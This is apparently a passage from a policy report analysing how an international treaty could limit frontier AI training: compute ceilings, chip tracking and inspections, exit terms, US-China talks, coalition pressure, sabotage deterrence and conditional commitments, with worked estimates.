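Members would first respond to violations with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. A member with credible evidence could act without the council's prior approval, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These measures, like the threats of force that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, might deter a small state but are unlikely to deter the United States or China. Either country could also block a council finding against itself.

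Inspections have the same weakness. The council could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, that rule would let either country send inspectors to the other.

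### How large would a secret training run be?

As before, dividing the number of operations by the combined speed of the chips gives the length of a training run. Scher and colleagues assume H100s that work on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, or about 10^15 operations a second each. With 1,000 chips, a run at the treaty's ceiling would take

10^24 / (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. At the 2025 price the chips would cost about $31 million. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, the same run would take about 29 days. Both figures assume that the developer already has the data and the engineers and succeeds at the first attempt.

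The next table uses the first set of assumptions. The power figures are based on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | 0.02 megawatts |
| 100 | 117 days | 160 years | 0.13 megawatts |
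| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1.6 years | 13 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days | 130 megawatts |

Inspectors would have little chance of catching a 12-day training run in time, but with present methods it would produce a model weaker than many that anyone can already download. To surpass the most capable models of 2025, a secret project would need tens of thousands of chips for many months, or more than 100,000 for a couple of months. The low ceiling on training runs therefore gives inspectors a margin for error, because the runs they are likely to miss are much smaller than those that would matter most.

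*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals, whose compute ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A training run at the highest ceiling would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 117 days. It would be far easier to detect than a run at a lower ceiling, but a developer could legally get much closer to whatever level turns out to be dangerous.

### Ways of finding chips, and how they fail

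A check would naturally start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it could trace to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would be a thousandth of that million. Records also show who owns a chip more often than where it is, and smuggled chips may have no accurate records.

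New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. If monitoring failed, governments could stop production. Chinese chipmakers would also have to admit inspectors, since a single unmonitored factory could supply a hidden data centre for years.

Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which stand out on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies have better images. A determined state could also hide a larger site. *Verifying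 International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that satellites would struggle to detect data centres under water.

Electricity use is another clue, since AI chips draw power steadily day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, so inspectors would have to visit a site to confirm what it was. A data centre drawing only 0.1 megawatts can't be picked out from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Foreign governments would need the local utility's cooperation to see the bills, and a military site could have its own generator or even a reactor.

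Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they have much better tools. They can install cameras, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, measure the traffic between chips, and rerun part of a declared job to check the declared result. Training usually needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables between machines can prevent training. If inspectors still have doubts, the operator can switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of the problem is largely solvable and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

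Devices built into chips could eventually report a chip's location or block an unlicensed job. Scher and colleagues think versions able to resist tampering by a competent government are two to five years away. Today's chips would need software updates, which their owners could decline. Even with the updates, an owner with physical access and a state's resources could probably defeat the protections.

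These tools work less well if developers don't need one large site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that training spread over many small clusters could exceed the draft's ceiling, and recommends memory limits, chip tracking and whistleblowing. The draft counts memory for this reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such training keeps improving, large runs might become physically undetectable within a decade.

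Spies, defectors and whistleblowers can reveal a project that satellites would miss, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Larger projects are more likely to be exposed this way. If each participant independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, but a project of 20 would have only an 18% chance. Real chances would be lower where the state punishes disclosure severely. A report can also come too late, as the one from the first defector from the Soviet germ-weapons programme did.

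No single method has to detect cheating with certainty. In the earlier example of two racing states, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection passed about 27%. Several independent methods together could plausibly reach that for a site with 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal, but probably not for one with 1,000 chips.

### Better algorithms shrink the target

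The margin in the draft depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that figure falls as researchers find more efficient methods. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the training of a model at Grok 4's level will fit under the 10^24 ceiling after

ln(500) / ln(g)

years. Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, which gives 5.7 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, or between nine years and three and a half. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists estimates as high as 60, at which the margin would last 18 months. If progress continued long enough, a home computer might be sufficient, and no inspector could watch them all.

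Scher and colleagues answer this objection with the restrictions on research. They also propose that larger permitted runs use only approved methods, and that the technical body test the resulting models and lower the ceiling if the models are more capable than expected. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview many of those people and notice if they disappeared into a secret programme.

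The ban on research is the weakest part of the draft treaty. A few people with ordinary computers can develop a new method, and Scher and colleagues admit that such work would be hard to detect. In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional challenge. It is modeled on the US rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen comes up with it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates the right to free speech.

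A limit on compute might by itself slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that pattern holds, researchers restricted to small runs would gain much less from new ideas. But the estimate relies on extrapolation, and a future innovation could work just as well at a small scale.

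AI that does research is a more immediate problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not good enough to contribute much to superintelligence just by running. A year later, Amodei argued for slowing down partly because AI was speeding up AI research. If he is right, existing models in a permitted data centre could look for better algorithms around the clock. Inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on, which is harder and much more intrusive than checking whether anybody is training new ones.

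### Chips and models already in circulation

If a treaty were signed today, millions of AI chips would already be in use. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the total. They would register the largest sites on the first day, sites with more than 1,000 H100s by day 10, and sites with more than 100 by day 100. Governments could buy chips from smaller owners, or house the chips at a monitored site and let the owners use them remotely.

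This schedule would secure most computing power quickly, since most of it sits in a few large data centres. It allows two years to find the smallest clusters, but the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. A hidden stock of chips would shrink over time, because chips wear out and their owners could not legally replace them. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of one million would fall to about 330,000 after five years, still more than enough to repeat Grok 4's training.

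The draft accepts that open-weight models already in circulation can't be recalled. Its 10^23 limit on further training is meant only to prevent large improvements to them. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s, which would not have to be monitored, would reach that limit in about 73 days. Enforcing the limit on small clusters would therefore depend mostly on the law and on informants.

Scher and colleagues can tolerate this as long as the models in circulation are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If they were, according to Barnett, a co-author of the draft, inspectors would have to control tiny clusters everywhere, because a few chips are enough to run a model. Even a dangerous model that its developer had kept secret would be a problem, because its weights fit on a hard drive and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The plan therefore works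 much better if governments adopt it before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Inspectors or spies?

An inspector who can tell what a data centre is computing may also learn its commercial or military secrets. The draft would make this problem worse by having the technical body pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. A French or Indian developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore have to expose its methods to both.

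In 1999, American officials admitted that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. Chinese officials would remember that and be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors, and American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

The draft has some protections for the inspected country. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, the country would have to accept each member of a challenge team, and sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. That last rule would reassure militaries, but it would also make a military site the obvious place to cheat. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial model. American and Soviet inspectors waited outside each other's missile factories and examined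 large vehicles as they left. Inspectors at a data centre's perimeter could measure power, heat and network traffic, though they would learn less than inspectors inside.

A complete shutdown would reveal the fewest secrets, since inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips had no power. Each exception for useful work would require them to see more. Governments may therefore have to give up some secrecy to keep their AI services.

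### Regulators who answer to politicians

Most plans also rely on national regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would give each country a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and the power to stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. The assumption of independence fits China poorly, because its regulators work under the Party's direction and often enforce rules in campaigns that follow its priorities. If leaders decided to protect a national champion, the regulator could hardly refuse, and it might overlook first one under-reported training run and then a larger one.

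Local officials are a separate problem, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a famous AI company might protect it in the same way.

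But a treaty may not need independent Chinese regulators. China's nuclear agencies also answer to the Party, yet they have technical expertise and work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Beijing wanted a limit, its control over companies and local officials could make enforcement quicker.

American regulators would face a similar problem. CAISI, which tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although federal law allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. A president who suspected China of cheating could press officials to ignore an American violation. State governments also compete for data centres, much as Chinese cities do. Courts, opposition politicians and a free press make a cover-up harder in the United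 States, but they might not learn of a classified project for years.

The draft treaty avoids part of this difficulty by sending each country's inspectors to the other. A Chinese inspector in Texas needs to be independent of Washington but not of Beijing. But each government would still search its own territory for undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

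### When would the limit end?

A government considering joining will want to know how it could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question, which earlier proposals mostly neglected. Members would give up potentially large economic gains, so they need some idea of how long the limits will last. Their views of the danger may also change within a few years. A state that sees no lawful way out may refuse to join, or may join and later cheat.

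Scher and colleagues are vague about when the limit would end. Their treaty has no expiry date, and they suggest lifting the limit once AI safety research has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods work. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limit in force indefinitely. A country that was behind might do so to catch up in other ways, which gives the leading country a reason not to sign.

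Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing a limit. Everybody can agree on whether a fixed date has passed, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies could stockpile chips as the date approached. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the danger, though harder to agree on. A period without AI accidents is easy to verify, but somebody who wanted to prolong the limit could cause an accident. The absence of accidents under a limit would also be poor evidence that AI would be safe without it.

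Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute ceiling. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to build one.

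The draft treaty instead requires 12 months' notice, and a departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. This would stop a member from using the treaty years to prepare for a race. Under Finke's terms, a state that left with 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training within two months of leaving. But nobody could force the United States or China to surrender its chips, and both would hesitate to promise to do so. Finke's terms would be easier to sign, but the limit would lapse after five years unless its members agreed to continue it, even if nobody had learned to control superintelligence by then.

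## Could a limit begin without every power?

A limit on frontier AI could begin without a worldwide treaty. One company or country could limit its own development, or the United States and China could make an agreement that others join later. A group of other countries could pressure them. Rivals could also threaten to sabotage any project that got too far ahead.

| Route | Who acts first | What they give up | What a hold-out can still do |
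|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | One company or country | Part of its lead, and some revenue | Keep training and catch up |
| US-China bargain | Washington and Beijing | Their freedom to race each other | Train on the chips it already has and run open-weight models |
| Outside coalition | Other countries, perhaps with one of the two | Trade, and perhaps access to the best models | Retaliate, find other suppliers or carry on |
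| Threat of sabotage | Any state able to attack a rival's project | Little at first, but it risks war | Hide, disperse or defend its project |

### One company waits

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. No incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

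The delay was only partial. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), although Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was still not good enough in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

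Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

Six weeks can shrink to a few days because research goes on in the meantime. A training run that starts in January can use everything researchers learned in November and December. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, six weeks of research makes the same chips about 14% more productive (3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14). Anthropic's researchers do have to work for six weeks longer without the new model's help. If that help would have made them 6% faster, an illustrative figure that fits Lifland's estimate, they lose

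42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress.

A shorter wait that applies to every new model would have more effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months.

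Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same group's model to superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed its arrival by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each generation of AI models. They are still far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one group's model of a process nobody has yet observed, so the ranking of the measures deserves more confidence than the number of days.

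OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but do not expect it to stop all progress. Developers could keep improving their existing models through later stages of training, which may be enough to turn those models into superhuman AI researchers. Companies would also accumulate discoveries they had not used. A rival could steal these, or a company that abandoned the limit could use them to catch up quickly.

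Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, then, but Chinese officials could verify little about it.

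### What China could do if America slowed alone

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a good case that if the United States slowed down, China would too, rather than carry on at full speed and take the lead, as is usually feared. Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones. They distil American models, copy methods that others have proved and buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had no one to follow.

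Those figures are based partly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The institute estimates that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories close about half of that lead through distillation.

This changes the earlier calculation, in which an 8-point American lead lasted about 14 months if American progress halved to 7 points a year and China carried on at 14. Suppose instead that half of China's progress comes from following. China's progress then falls to 10.5 points a year, and the lead lasts

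8 / (10.5 − 7) ≈ 2.3 years,

or about 27 months. The United States could therefore slow down alone for longer than its present lead suggests, though not for decades. The extra time would shrink if Chinese companies depended less on American models than ChinaTalk thinks, or if new safeguards had already stopped most distillation.

Lifland would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He first wants American companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A halt across the American industry would be much better evidence of good faith than one company's postponed training run, but it would need a government willing to order it.

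Many people inside the companies see the same difficulty. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for American support for an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

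### A hotline and "joint guardrails"

The United States and China have begun talks on AI. In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which refers to talks on AI in general.

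Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a limit on the talks, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

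Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and probably hire technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

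The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced little new in writing. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

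On 20 November Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him but gives no details of the guardrails or of when talks on them would start. The same day, Bessent said the leaders' understanding on military AI would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

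Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September result may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. According to VOA, he reasons that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would accept, in the short term, a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Trump's later remark suggests McGuire may be slightly too pessimistic, but it is weak evidence without a written text to support it.

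An incident channel lets governments communicate in a crisis, but it sets no limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles for nine years before first agreeing to cap them. A government may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

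The channel could still prepare for a limit. If the governments followed Triolo's advice, each would have people who knew what its companies were doing and whom the other side could contact. If a government reported an embarrassing accident before anyone else discovered it, its rival would also have a reason to trust it, which general speeches about safety do not provide.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a much larger bargain, in which the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years and check each other's compliance. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed, but accepts its point that existing AI could support years of economic growth during a pause.

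Once the United States and China had agreed, bringing in other countries would be comparatively easy. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and dozens of countries signed within a year. But that treaty mainly restricted other states. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to restrict themselves first, which is harder for them but would weaken India's old complaint about unequal treaties. The United States could also cut off most new chips to any country that stayed out.

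### Pressure from outside

Middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier AI industry, might act before the United States and China do. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and three colleagues proposed a way to do this in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025). Members of a coalition would ban work towards superintelligence at home and monitor one another. They would restrict trade in AI inputs with countries that continued the work, and increase the pressure as the coalition grew. As a last resort, they could invoke self-defence against a country that still did not stop.

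The idea depends on each new member making it less attractive for other countries to stay out. This worked for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside it and which every UN member eventually joined. But the United States, the largest producer, supported the protocol from the start, and its chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. No company could sell a substitute for winning an AI race, and Miotti's coalition would have to begin without the largest AI producer.

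In theory, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could stop most growth in frontier AI by withholding chipmaking machines, memory and chips. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be among the last to embargo it. The EU depends on American models and equipment and on Chinese minerals, which limits what it could do in their place.

Experience with Iran is discouraging too. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total and the Danish shipping company Maersk withdrew from Iran anyway, rather than lose access to American banks and customers. A coalition that cannot protect its companies from American pressure will struggle to impose sanctions on the United States. It could more realistically refuse to host dangerous projects that tried to relocate, train inspectors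 and have a treaty text ready in case the United States changed its position.

A coalition with only one of the two powers would differ greatly depending on which one joined. With the United States, it would have most of the world's compute and nearly all the suppliers of advanced chips. It could slow China through export controls while its own members slowed down, which is roughly what Amodei proposed in his first essay on pacing. If the American companies did not slow down, the coalition would only be containing China, as Beijing already suspects. With China instead, the coalition could withhold rare earths and perhaps some equipment, but it would include none of the leading developers.

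### The threat of sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would have a strong reason to disable the project, first covertly and, if that failed, by open attack. If every power expected this, none would gain by seeking dominance. The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists to some extent.

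Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, still fears what such a project might produce. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

Stopping a project is not the same as making its owner regret having tried. In the lower-risk version of the earlier two-state example, racing alone was worth 5 points. If sabotage succeeds with probability x and costs the racing state K, its expected gain is

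5(1 − x) − Kx.

At x = 0.5, racing is still worthwhile unless K is more than 5. Sabotage that only delays a project might therefore lead to another, better hidden attempt. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme.

Detection is harder than in the nuclear case. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that deterrence of this kind has an observability problem, because outsiders can see data centres and chip purchases but not how close a developer is to a breakthrough. False alarms would be common if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of being close in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would notice 80% of real cases but also raise the alarm in 5% of the others. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

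0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049) ≈ 25%,

so three out of four attacks would hit a project that was not close to success.

A government whose data centre was attacked might not know that its rival planned no further attacks. It could mistake the attack for the start of a wider war and strike back, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing this danger by agreeing on what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of each other's work. Those steps need talks and some inspection, so stable deterrence starts to resemble the treaty it was supposed to replace. The threat may be more useful as a reason for both sides to negotiate than as a policy in its own right.

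### Promises that wait for others

A conditional commitment lets a state accept a limit without going first. The state signs now, but its duties begin only once the other states it names have signed.

A promise that takes effect only if both states sign removes the fear of holding back alone. In the higher-risk version of the two-state example, each state had to be 62% confident that its rival would hold back before it would do so itself. With the conditional promise, a state whose rival refuses to sign is still free to race and has lost nothing. If the rival signs, each gets 0 instead of the −22.5 it would get from a shared race. A state can therefore sign without trusting its rival at all. The same is true in the lower-risk prisoner's dilemma, where a shared race is worth −13.5 to each state.

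Trust matters again once the limit takes effect, because a signatory might cheat if inspectors were too slow to catch it. A conditional promise would also fail to persuade a leader who preferred a race to mutual restraint, as Trump's remarks about winning suggest he does. But it would at least show which leaders reject a limit outright and which use the other side's refusal as an excuse.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Amodei should say so if he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and should stop giving China as a reason if he would still oppose one. Anthropic had already pledged in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. That is a fair criticism of the pledge as a means of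 slowing AI, but such a promise is easy to make, so governments could begin with one.

A treaty that can take effect only after certain named states ratify it gives each of them a veto. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. India, which was on the list, objected to the requirement as an attempt to pressure it into joining. If each of 44 states independently had a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 1% (0.9^44). A shorter list gives fewer governments a veto, but the treaty could then take effect with more states outside it.

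The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, rather than ratification by a list of named states. An AI treaty could use shares of compute instead. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72% and China about 10%, so a two-thirds threshold would require the United States but not China, and any threshold above 90% would require both. The remaining states could join later without delaying the start, although the shares would need regular updates as countries bought chips.

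Under a conditional treaty, nobody has to slow down until the last required country signs, and in AI even a year's wait could be too long. Governments could reduce this risk by applying the milder duties, such as incident reporting and the registration of large data centres, to each country as soon as it signs. Only the limit on training would then depend on both the United States and China joining.
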